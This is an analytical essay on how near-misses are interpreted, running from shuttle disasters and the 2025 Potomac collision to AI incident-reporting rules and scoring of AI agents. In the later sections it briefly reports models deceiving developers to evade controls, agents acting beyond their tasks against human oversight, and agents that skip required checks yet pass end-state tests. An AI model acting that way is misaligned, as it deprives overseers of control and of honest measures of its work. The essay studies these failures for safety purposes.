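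A frightening escape doesn't necessarily make people safer, and it can leave them less able to handle another close call soon afterward. The Association for Psychological Science's *Crash Risks May Spike Immediately After a Near Miss* describes an experiment in which Dariusz Dolinski and Ewa Odachowska put volunteers in a driving simulator. In busy city traffic, drivers who had just had a near-miss were almost three times as likely to crash in a dangerous situation as drivers who hadn't. The experiment measured how people drove rather than how they interpreted the escape, so it doesn't show that seeing a near-miss as a sign of vulnerability causes crashes.

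People who read a near-miss as a warning do tend to take more care when they have more time to think. Whether they should take more care depends on the remaining risk. Suppose the agent's next job involves a smaller database, whose loss would cost $60,000, and an engineer would still charge $400 to do the job by hand. The table shows the expected loss from using the agent at three companies from the earlier calculations, before and after one harmless deletion in ten jobs.

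| What the company knows about its barriers | Expected loss before | Expected loss after | Cheaper choice after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tested backup fails one time in 100 | $6 | $11 | Agent |
| Nothing | $300 | $364 | Agent |
| Stray copies exist for half of its databases | $300 | $545 | Engineer |

The near-miss was bad news for all three companies, but it should change the decision only at the third. A manager who always found such escapes alarming would hire the engineer every time, which would be right only at the third company. If she always found them reassuring, she would keep using the agent and be right at the other two, but she would be wrong to think that the risk had fallen.

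Tinsley and colleagues have good reason to call it illegitimate to feel safer after a lucky escape. But people who feel less safe have not necessarily estimated the danger correctly. A vivid description could make all three managers equally anxious, even though the expected loss at the third company is about 50 times that at the first.

A company that knows little about its barriers and has a lot to lose still has some reason to lean towards alarm. Hiring the engineer unnecessarily wastes at most $400 a job, while the cost of wrongly trusting the agent grows with the value of the records. If losing them would cost $500,000, as in the original story, the company that knows nothing about its barriers faces an expected loss of about $3,000 on the next job. It should hire the engineer, and should have done so before the near-miss, when the expected loss was already $2,500. At the company with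 the tested backup, the expected loss is still only about $90, and a manager frightened into hiring the engineer would spend $400 to avoid it.

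## How have organisations read repeated near-misses?

Most of the experiments described so far asked each person to consider a single near-miss. Organisations often see the same kind of near-miss many times, which gives them much better evidence, and they have inspectors, committees and written grades for assessing it. Yet NASA knew for years about the faults that eventually destroyed two of its space shuttles, and before each launch its managers formally decided that the shuttle was safe to fly.

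### Challenger

On 28 January 1986, the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people on board died. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the booster rockets. Each joint had two rubber seals, called O-rings, with the second as a backup. The designers intended that hot gas would never damage either ring. But on the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, gas burned away part of one, and the shuttle still landed safely. Engineers found similar erosion after later flights.

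NASA's rating of the joint became more severe during these years, but what NASA did changed very little. In December 1982 it stopped classifying the joint as having a working backup, because the second ring might not seal once the joint flexed under pressure. This put the joint among the parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle, and managers waived the rule that required a backup. In April 1985 the first ring in one joint failed to seal at all, and gas damaged the second. NASA then imposed a launch constraint, which should have stopped flights until somebody solved the problem, but managers waived it before every launch it covered, including Challenger's.

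Some people at NASA treated the damage as reassuring. In one case the gas had burned a ring to a third of the depth at which a cut would make it fail, and they called this a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, rejected the argument because a safety factor is spare strength in a part that is working as intended, and these rings were not meant to erode at all. No one understood the erosion well enough to know how deep the next burn would be, either. The commission concluded that NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had accepted growing risk apparently because they "got away with it last time".

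Challenger was lost on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. Feynman found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100,000, while working engineers put it nearer one in 100. The 24 earlier safe flights could not settle that disagreement, because even if the engineers were right, there was a 79% chance that all 24 would succeed. The O-ring erosion seen on some of those flights was much better evidence of the risk, because it was a precursor to failure.

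On the evening before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers warned that cold would make the rings less reliable. The people discussing the warning looked only at flights with damaged rings, and the data seemed inconclusive because damage had occurred on both warm and cold days. When the commission added the undamaged flights, the pattern was obvious. Rings were damaged on three of the 20 flights where they were at 66°F or warmer, and on all four flights where they were at 63°F or colder. Challenger launched at about 36°F. People could have seen the danger by comparing the damaged flights with the uneventful ones that had made them feel safe.

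### Columbia

Seventeen years later, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the left wing. When Columbia returned on 1 February 2003, hot gas entered through the hole and destroyed the shuttle, killing another crew of seven. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that foam had come off on more than 80% of the 79 flights for which it had pictures.

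The original requirements did not allow the tank to shed debris that could damage the shuttle. NASA took the early damage seriously, but over the years came to treat foam strikes as a repair job between flights. In October 2002, foam from the same part of the tank dented a booster. NASA had classified earlier losses from that area as in-flight anomalies, which required it to resolve the problem before flying again. This time managers only asked for a study of the cause, and they let the deadline slip until after Columbia was due home. The O-ring problem had received stricter classifications, which managers then waived, while the foam received a milder one.

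The board thought that every safe landing had made engineers and managers more inclined to see foam loss as inevitable and either harmless or an acceptable risk. They had more reason for confidence than the people who waived the O-ring constraint, because dozens of strikes had done only minor damage. But most of those strikes were poor evidence of what a large piece would do to the front edge of a wing. After the accident, investigators fired a block of foam at a wing panel and made a hole about 16 inches across. NASA could have run the same test before the accident. In the terms used earlier, it had plenty of evidence about *p*, the chance of a strike, but had inferred *q*, the chance that a strike would be fatal, from non-fatal strikes that were mostly of a different kind.

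### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied NASA's records and interviewed people involved in the Challenger decision for her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She found that managers had mostly followed NASA's rules, although many people believed they had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives to keep to a schedule. Engineers would report a sign of danger, and the organisation would acknowledge the extra risk, review the evidence and accept the damage as tolerable. The shuttle's safe return then supported the same conclusion the next time. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, the gradual acceptance of a known anomaly as normal because it has not yet caused an accident.

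Even if nobody makes a reckless decision, the process can greatly increase the damage an organisation accepts. Suppose inspectors accept any damage up to 10% worse than the worst the system has already survived. After eight flights that each reach the current limit, they will accept more than twice as much damage as they did at the start.

Outcome bias can contribute to normalization of deviance, but it distorts one person's view of one decision, whereas in normalization of deviance a group changes the standard it uses to judge later decisions. An engineer who joined NASA in 1985 might have read that a certain amount of erosion was acceptable and approved the next launch on that basis, without knowing how any particular flight had ended. Hiding the last flight's result from her would have prevented outcome bias, but the standard she applied already depended on the results of earlier flights.

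Vaughan also warned against judging NASA by how clear the danger looks now. At the time, the warning signs often seemed weak, had become routine, or were mixed with reassuring ones. Her account explains how reasonable people could accept the erosion, but a history of eroded rings was still no reason to expect the next ring to hold.

### What US airlines learned

Two shuttle losses at one agency cannot show how organisations usually respond to near-misses. In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) used data from 1990 to 2007 to examine whether US commercial airlines had fewer accidents after experiencing accidents and near-misses of different kinds.

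They used a fixed-effects Poisson regression. A Poisson model suits counts of rare events such as crashes, where most totals are zero or very small. With fixed effects, the model compares each airline with itself at other times, so a permanent difference between airlines, such as one flying mainly over mountains, cannot produce the result.

Airlines improved after their own accidents and after other airlines' accidents. They also improved after near-misses in which the possible danger was obvious, but not after those with no clear sign of serious danger. Madsen told The Daily Universe, a student newspaper, that airlines pay more attention to near-misses than any other industry, but that the near-misses that people consider benign "might be slipping through the cracks" (*BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety*, 2016).

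This fits the laboratory finding that people take a near-miss more seriously when they can see how it might have ended. But the lack of improvement after benign events may not be a mistake. "Near-miss" is a broad term in aviation. Georgetown University, where two of the researchers worked, cites an international definition that includes any occurrence, other than an accident, that could have affected the safety of a flight. Some of these events were probably harmless, and an airline would have lost nothing by ignoring them. To show that airlines missed a chance to learn, researchers would need to identify benign events that shared causes with later accidents, as the foam strikes did.

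The improvements could also be due to chance. An airline that happens to have two accidents in one year will usually have fewer the next, even if it changes nothing, because its bad year was partly bad luck. That cannot explain why airlines improved after other companies' accidents, although new industry-wide regulations might. The study is still valuable because it does not rely on picking out airlines that crashed and searching their histories for warnings.

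### The collision near Reagan National Airport

On 29 January 2025, a US Army helicopter and a regional jet collided over the Potomac River as the jet was about to land at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The helicopter had been following a route along the river that crossed beneath the approach to one of the runways. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, found in its urgent report *Deconflict Airplane and Helicopter Traffic* (2025) that a helicopter flying over the east bank at 200 feet, the maximum height for that stretch, would pass only about 75 feet below a jet on a normal approach. Crews relied mainly on seeing each other to avoid a collision.

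Aircraft had come close many times before. The NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), gives radar-based counts for the 944,179 commercial take-offs and landings between October 2021 and December 2024. The two smaller groups in the table are included in the largest.

| Distance between an airliner and a helicopter | Encounters | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | 15,214 | One in 62 operations |
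| Under 600 feet sideways and 400 feet vertically | 210 | One in 4,500 |
| Under 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically | 85 | One in 11,100 |

The report gives the last group as 0.004% of operations, but 85 out of 944,179 is 0.009%. The number of close encounters depends heavily on the distance chosen and on the source. Price (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, says the first estimates of close encounters conflicted with later ones. The largest figure also includes encounters in which both crews may have had each other in sight and kept a legal distance, because radar does not show what the pilots could see. It is a count of occasions when something could have gone wrong, and most were probably much further from a collision than the 85.

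The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, held most of the data. It had radar records, controllers' reports and some access to pilots' reports. But it used one of its radar systems mainly to study efficiency and had never used it to track these encounters. Another system automatically flagged 874 risky encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision, although pilots and controllers had reported several close calls in that period. Homendy (2026), the safety board's chairwoman, told a congressional committee in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that the reviewers concentrated on whether anyone had broken a rule. That approach could not reveal the main problem, because pilots could follow the rules exactly and still pass 75 feet apart.

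The other organisations knew much less. PSA Airlines, which operated the jet, saw reports from its own pilots and data on cockpit collision alerts, but not the radar measurements of how close aircraft had come. The Army did not take part in the national programme for sharing safety data. Its own near-miss database held 24 events from October 2019 to February 2025, none of them near the airport. Yet over 13 months, 260 of the 523 helicopter flights on the relevant stretch of the route exceeded the height limit at least once. Helicopter crews often did not know that they had set off a collision alert in an airliner. When one operator learned that its aircraft had done this, it changed its procedures.

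Some controllers did read the encounters as warnings. After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, a group of them proposed moving or closing that part of the route, and they repeated the proposal in later years. Managers did not adopt it, and members of the group recalled getting no explanation. The controllers also asked the FAA to mark danger spots on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused, partly because it used the term "hotspots" only for places on the ground.

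Homendy describes the change in everyday practice as normalization of deviance. Controllers had a "make it work" attitude to heavy traffic, and their main barrier against a collision was helicopter pilots saying that they could see an airliner and would avoid it. One Army instructor told investigators that he sometimes said this before he had spotted a distant aircraft. Each time he did so and nothing happened, the airport's record stayed clean and controllers had another reason to trust such reports, although the reports had become less reliable.

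This differs somewhat from what Vaughan found at NASA, where formal reviews accepted the damage. Here, front-line staff gradually departed from the written rules under pressure to keep aircraft moving, and managers accepted a route that was dangerous even when everyone followed those rules. The term fits both cases, but it should not suggest that everyone at an organisation has stopped seeing the danger. The controllers who proposed moving the route understood the danger well but did not have the authority to make the change.

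The control tower's conflict alerts had also become routine. In the half hour before the accident, they were audible in the background of 18 of the controller's transmissions. The board cites an estimate that 81% to 87% of such alerts are a nuisance. If so, a controller is right to think the next alert is probably unimportant, but he may still be slow to respond to one that matters. That night, the controller responded about six seconds after the alert began by asking the helicopter crew whether they could see the jet, and they said they could.

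### Starliner's grade

An organisation may also change its view of an event long afterwards. In June 2024, NASA launched the first crew aboard Boeing's Starliner capsule. As the capsule approached the International Space Station, several thrusters failed and it lost some ability to manoeuvre, but it regained enough control to dock. NASA later brought it back empty, and the two astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, stayed in space for about nine months before returning in another company's capsule.

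In February 2026, 17 months after the empty capsule landed, NASA classified the flight as a Type A mishap, the most serious class. Bloomberg Government's *Boeing Starliner Mishap Labeled One of Worst NASA Disasters* (2026) notes that Challenger and Columbia are in the same category. NASA Watch's *Boeing Starliner* (2026) quotes NASA's reasons: the capsule had lost manoeuvrability, the flight's problems had been costly, and there had been "potential for a significant mishap".

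NASA had used almost the same words about an earlier flight that it graded less severely. In December 2019, Starliner flew without a crew and failed to reach the station. NASA designated the flight's anomalies a "high visibility close call", saying that nobody had been injured but a significant mishap could have occurred. Potential harm was therefore enough to justify an investigation both times, but not enough by itself for the top grade. The 2024 flight had a crew, a loss of control and a large financial cost, and at least the financial cost was an actual loss.

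Cost is a poor measure of how close two astronauts came to dying. A thruster failure that was cheap to fix but put them in the same danger would deserve the same urgency. NASA's statement doesn't make clear whether such a flight would have received the same grade, so it is weak evidence that the agency now grades events by what might have happened. The grade is also very coarse, since it covers both the loss of a shuttle with everyone on board and a flight that brought both astronauts home unharmed.

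The inquiry behind the new grade began in February 2025, when NASA asked an independent team to examine technical, organisational and cultural causes, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming*. When NASA published the findings, it quoted its administrator, Jared Isaacman, as saying that Starliner had faced problems throughout its uncrewed and crewed missions, and that although Boeing built the capsule, NASA had accepted it and launched two people in it. The problems on the earlier flights had therefore given NASA some warning before it put a crew on board. How much warning depends on whether those problems had the same causes as the trouble in 2024, which cannot be determined from the number of problems.

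### Nuclear close calls

Shuttle engineers and crash investigators eventually learned how their near-misses could end. Nuclear weapons experts have a long list of alarms and accidents to interpret, but no accidental nuclear war to compare them with. They disagree about whether that record is due to good safeguards or luck.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that the US nuclear forces had been much more accident-prone than their record suggested. He examined false warnings and accidents from the Cold War and found that safeguards could themselves create danger. In the 1960s, for example, the US Air Force kept a bomber flying near its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland so that the crew could check whether the base had been attacked if it fell silent. In January 1968, one of these bombers caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base with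 four hydrogen bombs on board. If it had hit the base or a bomb had gone off, the crash might have been mistaken for an attack.

A 2014 report from Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, also treats nuclear near-misses as evidence of vulnerability. It concludes that the world has been lucky, and that individuals prevented disaster on several occasions, often by disobeying protocol or political guidance. Tertrais (2017), in *“On the brink”—really?*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He examined 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents and argues that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge behaved responsibly and none of the events came very close to nuclear war.

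Both sides credit human judgment, so much of their dispute is about whether to count it as a barrier. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system wrongly reported several incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false and reported it as a malfunction. If most officers in his position would have done the same, the system had a reliable safeguard, but if most would have passed the warning on as real, the world was lucky that he was on duty. Even if he had passed it on, war would not necessarily have followed, because his superiors might have doubted it.

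Historians could make progress by establishing which safeguards had failed in each event, whether those still standing between it and a launch were independent, and what orders the people responsible for them had. Records of drills and other false alarms would help show whether an officer who stopped a false alarm from escalating was unusual. Evidence that several untouched safeguards usually remained would support Tertrais, while evidence that the outcome had often depended on one person's improvisation, or that one fault could disable several safeguards at once, would support Sagan and Chatham House.

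The decades without a nuclear war are not enough to show whether the risk is 1% or 0.1% a year. The chance of getting through 80 years without a nuclear war would be 45% at the higher risk and 92% at the lower. That record is only about twice as likely at the lower risk, so someone who began with good reasons to believe the risk was higher need not change their mind.

The list of known events is also biased and incomplete, and Andrew Bennett notes that it will remain so because governments keep much of the relevant data secret. He expects the true number of close calls to be higher than the number in public sources. A longer list would raise the estimate of how often dangerous events begin, but if routine checks stopped the missing events early, those events would also be evidence that the checks work. Bennett suggests comparing close calls with cases in which leaders came nowhere near using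 nuclear weapons, to find out what makes their use more likely.

### Cases chosen for how they ended

Most accounts of Challenger, Columbia and the collision over the Potomac also lack this kind of comparison. People study the earlier near-misses in these cases because a disaster followed, which can make near-misses seem to predict disaster much more reliably than they do.

Suppose 1,000 organisations run similar systems and ten of them have a major accident. Investigators find a history of near-misses at nine of the ten, and newspapers report that 90% of accidents had warning signs. But suppose 500 of the 990 organisations without an accident had similar near-misses. Then 509 organisations had near-misses, and nine of them (1.8%) had an accident. Of the 491 organisations without near-misses, one (0.2%) had an accident. Near-misses were a useful warning, since organisations that had them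 were about nine times as likely to have an accident, but 98% of those organisations had no major accident.

Near-misses can still be worth acting on. If an accident would cost $100 million, a 1.8% risk has an expected cost of about $1.8 million, so a $200,000 repair that removed most of the risk would be well worth the money. An organisation that made the repair would usually never learn whether it had prevented an accident. A critic could then call the repair wasteful because no accident had occurred elsewhere either, which would be outcome bias in the other direction.

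Reagan National shows how hard it can be to identify the dangerous case beforehand. From February 2020 to February 2025, airliners' collision-avoidance systems ordered evasive manoeuvres there 13.9 times per 10,000 flights, against a national average of 21.7. The airport ranked 114th of the 257 that the FAA tracked. Anyone using that measure to look for trouble would probably have started elsewhere.

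However, the measure had a serious gap where jets passed just above the helicopter route, because the system withholds these orders below 900 feet during a descent. The two aircraft collided at about 300 feet. The radar counts covered that area, but it is unclear how unusual they were. There is no standard measure of when aircraft are too close, so the counts cannot be compared fairly between airports. After the collision, the FAA analysed helicopter routes at other US airports but left out Reagan National. The NTSB has asked the FAA to define a close encounter objectively and publish every one it records, including those at airports that have never had a collision.

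## How does actual harm enter the grading of AI failures?

Unlike close encounters between aircraft, AI failures have several official definitions, most of which are based on harm. A failure that hurt nobody may therefore get a low grade or not count as an incident at all. If a rule considers only damage, even an unbiased reviewer has to grade the two endings of the database story differently.

A regulator may have good reasons to collect reports only of failures that did damage, but it is a mistake to later use those reports to measure how dangerous AI systems are or how well people run them.

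### What the rules count as an incident

The OECD separates an AI incident, which leads to harm, from an AI hazard, which could plausibly lead to an incident. A near-miss is a hazard under these definitions, so people can still count it.

The EU's AI Act has no category for near-misses in its incident-reporting rules. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report "serious incidents", which Article 3 defines as those that lead to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that harm must already have occurred in all four cases, with a partial exception for fundamental rights. A near-miss could still reach a regulator through Article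 20, which requires providers to inform the authorities if they learn that a high-risk system presents a risk.

The EU also has a voluntary Code of Practice for companies that make general-purpose models. It mostly follows the Act's list of harms, but it adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A company that follows the Code would report such a theft even if nobody had yet used the stolen model to hurt anyone.

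California's SB 53 has a stricter harm requirement. According to Gomez and colleagues, the theft of a model's weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it leads to injury, death or property damage. They identify one kind of event that a developer must report without confirmed harm, which is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls. The deception must show a materially increased risk of catastrophe and happen outside a test designed to provoke deception.

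*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes both California's law and New York's RAISE Act, which applies from 2027, as covering only a handful of developers and only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control. The laws may be narrower than this description suggests. A reader would expect any serious security breach to count, but in California the breach must also have harmed someone or something.

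The most recent of these texts, published on 16 October 2026 by three US agencies (the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency), takes a different approach. It sets out practices for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents. According to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026), a control incident occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise human oversight or the limits on its task. A control near-miss is an event that stops short of this but presents a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

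Under the guidance, an agent that breaks out of its limits has caused a control incident even if it harms nobody. A "near-miss" is an event in which an agent almost breaks out. Many events that safety researchers would call near-misses are therefore full incidents.

| Text | Must harm have occurred? | Can increased risk be enough? | Is severity graded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD definitions | Yes for an incident, no for a hazard | Yes, as a hazard | Roughly: both terms have a "serious" version, and the worst incidents are "disasters" |
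| EU AI Act, Articles 3 and 73 | Yes, with a partial exception for fundamental rights | No | No scale, but deaths and infrastructure failures have shorter deadlines |
| EU Code of Practice | Usually, but a serious security breach also counts | Not by itself | No scale, but deadlines run from two to 15 days depending on the event |
| California's SB 53 | For most events | Only if a model deceives its developer to evade controls | No scale |
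| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Probably for most events, if its terms match California's | Probably only in similarly narrow cases | No scale |
| US guidance on control incidents | No | Yes, as a near-miss, if the risk is of a control incident | Yes, the practices include severity scoring |

Under the OECD's definitions, the database story would be an incident if the records were permanently lost and a hazard if they weren't, although someone might count the morning's outage as a small incident. Neither ending would qualify as a catastrophe in California, where an event must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in property damage. Under the US guidance, both endings would probably be incidents because the agent went beyond its task in each.

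Harm can still influence the result. A reviewer who knows that the records were restored by lunch may decide that the deletion wasn't "significant". If the company later bases its severity score on actual damage, the lucky deletion will go to the bottom of the list even if it counts as an incident.

The guidance has other limits. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* says that organisations share information about control incidents and near-misses voluntarily. If an outsider had tricked the agent into deleting the records, the event would not be a control incident, because the agencies count actions that an adversary directs as instructed. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga objects to this exclusion and adds that the guidance is not written for outside organisations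 whose systems an agent breaks into. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the standards institute is considering further guidance on malfunctions and unintended actions that may cause harm, which could cover more of these cases.

### From a harmless failure to a grade

Gomez and colleagues designed eight questions for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response, and applied them step by step to ten real cases. Each case ended with one of three results: escalate (countries need to coordinate), alert (they should share information or offer support) or discard.

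In one case, security researchers took under three minutes to get into an exposed database at Moltbook, an online platform for AI agents. They obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. On a scale from 1 to 5, Gomez and colleagues rated the actual harm at 2 to 3 and the potential harm, if someone had exploited the weakness, at 4 to 5.

The question about severity requires harm of at least level 4, so the Moltbook case did not pass it. The case became an alert instead of being discarded only because the last of the eight questions is whether a near-miss has revealed a weakness that affects other systems. If criminals had found the database first and caused level 4 harm in several countries, the same weakness would have led to escalation.

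This difference is reasonable as long as the result describes the response. Countries have more to coordinate when criminals are using stolen tokens than when researchers have found and reported a hole. But an alert doesn't mean Moltbook's security was better than that of a company whose case led to escalation, so it would be a mistake to compare companies' security by counting escalations.

Gomez and colleagues recommend immediately escalating three kinds of event, whether or not anyone has been hurt: a model helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of a model's weights, and a developer's loss of control over a model. They borrowed the idea from the World Health Organization, whose rules require countries to report even a single case of smallpox. They recommend such a rule when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely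 without action, and nobody can see both the dangerous event and the harm it leads to.

The last condition is common with AI. A developer may see that its model gave someone dangerous help, but not what that person did next. A hospital or police force may see the injury without knowing that a model was involved. If the law requires a report only after harm, the developer may never learn that it had to report anything.

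Actual harm isn't always enough for a high grade either. In one case, OpenAI allegedly failed to alert the authorities to violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting. Gomez and colleagues discarded the case because they did not consider AI a cause of the attack. They also acknowledge that other assessors might grade some of the ten cases differently.

### Which failures get into a database

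Public databases include harmless failures more readily than the law does. The AI Incident Database, which volunteers helped build from news reports, includes alleged harms and some near-misses, and the OECD's monitor collects hazards as well as incidents. But both depend largely on the news, and journalists have less reason to report a failure that did no damage. Mengesha and colleagues warn that such databases contain too many sudden, dramatic events reported in English and too few slow or widespread harms.

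Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, checked how much this matters for self-driving cars. California requires companies that test such cars on public roads to report every collision within ten days. The researchers compared these reports with the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The database recorded zero to four incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The monthly counts had a correlation of only 0.12, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Allowing for delays in news coverage raised the correlation to at most 0.20, which was not statistically significant.

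The two records even moved in opposite directions once the robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. With its cars off the road, Cruise's collisions fell to almost zero. But the AI Incident Database showed a small rise in risk, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to the extra press coverage.

California's collision reports are much better evidence than the news, but they also cover only incidents involving contact, so they leave out a car that brakes an inch from a cyclist. An analyst who wants to know how often cars come that close needs another source, such as the cars' own sensor records.

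Researchers can avoid this problem by defining events without reference to their outcomes. Mengesha and colleagues looked for conversations in which an AI system encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, among US users who had sought support. A conversation counted whether or not the user came to harm. They used a language model to search the AI Incident Database and estimate how many such conversations each entry described. The estimated totals were two for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025.

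That is not evidence of a 5,000-fold increase. The 2025 figure comes from only 12 entries. Six are individual cases, three are reports of safety tests, and three describe many conversations at once. Almost all of the increase must come from the last three, one of which uses figures that OpenAI published about its own users. A company that looks for harmless failures and discloses them can therefore appear far more dangerous than one that doesn't look.

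### What severity scores measure

Readers of an incident database may take an incident's severity score as a measure of how serious the failure was. Abraham and colleagues analysed the scores of 75 incidents involving self-driving cars and driver-assistance systems between 2014 and early 2025. They found that 33 were rated negligible and 39 minor, together 96% of the total, while three were rated substantial and none severe.

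The ratings measure effects on national security, so they don't prove that most of these failures were trivial or that reviewers gave low grades to narrow escapes. The 75 incidents include a fatal Tesla crash in 2016 and the death of a pedestrian struck by an Uber test car in 2018. Neither is among the three incidents rated substantial, so both must have been rated negligible or minor. The three were a navigation app's directions during a wildfire, allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance software, and the Cruise accident.

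Abraham and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but they used the ratings to calculate a trend. They gave a negligible incident a weight of 1, a minor one 3, a substantial one 10 and a severe one 50, for a total of 180 across all 75 incidents. If they had rated only the two fatal crashes as severe, the total would have been about 275. They report weak evidence that severity rose over time, but readers can learn little about road safety from a trend that counts a death as minor.

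The MIT AI Incident Tracker has more detailed scores. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) describes a June 2026 version with 1,498 incidents. Each incident has 30 ratings from 0 to 5. They cover ten kinds of harm, such as physical, financial and privacy harm, with separate ratings for direct harm, indirect harm and harm inferred from the information about the incident.

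The "inferred" rating may cover only harm that probably occurred but that the report didn't mention, and not harm that could have occurred. In the database story, a coder could infer that customers lost money during the outage but still have nowhere to record that the company nearly lost all its data. A tracker needs a separate rating for potential severity if users are to find near-misses by score.

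Low scores are also easy to misinterpret in aggregate. Giudici and colleagues calculated how unevenly each kind of harm was spread across the five positive severity levels, and suggested that the most concentrated kinds may deserve closer examination. Environmental and infrastructure harm were the most concentrated. They also had the lowest severity scores on a separate measure, so they apparently ranked highest because nearly all incidents had the same low rating for them. Giudici and colleagues warn that high concentration doesn't mean high severity, but a reader who missed that warning could direct money to the categories with the least recorded harm.

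The collection of 1,331 incidents involving children in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes events in which a child plausibly faced a credible worst-case risk, even if no harm was confirmed. Coders could add a worst-case flag when the reports left it unclear whether harm had fully occurred.

That flag deals with uncertainty about what happened, not luck. In one of Jiao and colleagues' cases, a school's weapons-detection system near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. They classified the harm as a loss of rights and freedoms rather than a physical harm because he had no bodily injury. That accurately records what happened to him, but armed officers had gone to confront a teenager they believed had a gun, and someone searching the collection for physical dangers would not find the case under that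 heading.

### Scoring an agent by its final result

Developers also grade AI agents before any incident, by giving them tasks and scoring the results. The simplest method is to check only the end state, such as whether the right database was deleted and the others remain. τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents released in 2024, largely works this way, comparing the company's database at the end of a conversation with the one a correct agent would have left. Even if the rules require the agent to get the customer's confirmation before changing a booking, an agent that skips this step can still pass as long as it makes the right change.

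An agent can even pass some tests by doing nothing. In a 2025 review of agent tests, Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that never acted would score 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks, because many of them correctly end with the records unchanged.

Another test, ST-WebAgentBench, checks whether agents that use business websites follow the organisation's policies along the way. When its developers tested three agents, on average less than two-thirds of the completed tasks were done without breaking a policy. Grading only the final results would have counted many tasks in which an agent broke a policy as successes.

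Suppose the manager wants to compare two agents on 100 test deletions, each of which requires the agent to check the database's name against the job ticket. The first agent never checks, and deletes the wrong database once in 200 jobs on average, so it has a 61% chance of scoring 100% on the test. The second agent always checks, but it stops to ask for help in two unclear cases and leaves those jobs unfinished, so it scores 98%. If the first agent does score 100%, a manager who sees only the scores will probably choose it. Counting the checks would show her that it skipped all 100.

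Scoring an AI agent only on whether its result is right has the same problem as judging a system by its accidents when their precursors are much more common. Training an agent on these scores can make the problem worse, because the agent gets full reward for skipping a check whenever the result happens to be right.

End-state scoring still has advantages. It takes little effort, and two people who compare the same databases will get the same answer. It also gives credit for good methods the test's designers didn't think of, whereas a test that demanded one exact sequence of steps would penalise an agent for finding a safer one. With enough realistic tasks, the results also reveal the risk. After 2,000 jobs, the agent that never checks would have deleted about ten wrong databases. But few tests are that large, and the failures that matter most may be even rarer.

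A better test would check both the result and the few steps that are dangerous to skip. The US definition of a control incident follows similar logic. *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, a Eurasia Review opinion piece about the new guidance, points out that an agent can work towards an approved goal by a route nobody approved. A test that checks only whether the agent reached the goal cannot detect this.

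### People and language models as judges

A reviewer who reads the full record of what an agent did could still be swayed by the outcome. The experiments on surgeons, gamblers and project managers make this likely, but in all of them people judged other people. These experiments don't show how large the bias is when people judge an AI agent, or whether a language model used as a grader has it.

Reviewers have less reason to rely on the outcome when they grade an AI agent than when they grade a person. A bad result can be a clue to something a person knew and didn't disclose, but a company usually has a log of what its agent read and did. The company can also rerun the agent from the same starting point, whereas a person would remember the earlier attempts. If the agent skips a check in 60 of 200 runs, the reviewer has a good estimate of how often it does so, and the outcome of any one run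 adds almost nothing.

These advantages depend on reliable records. Eurasia Review warns that an agent's fluent explanation of its own conduct is no substitute for logs and accounts from the people affected. A reviewer with only the explanation is closer to an investigator questioning a witness.

Language models already do some of this judging. One searched for conversations about self-harm, and Abraham and colleagues used another to sort incidents into categories of risk. If a model rated a failure as less severe because the reported outcome was good, it could repeat that error across thousands of entries.

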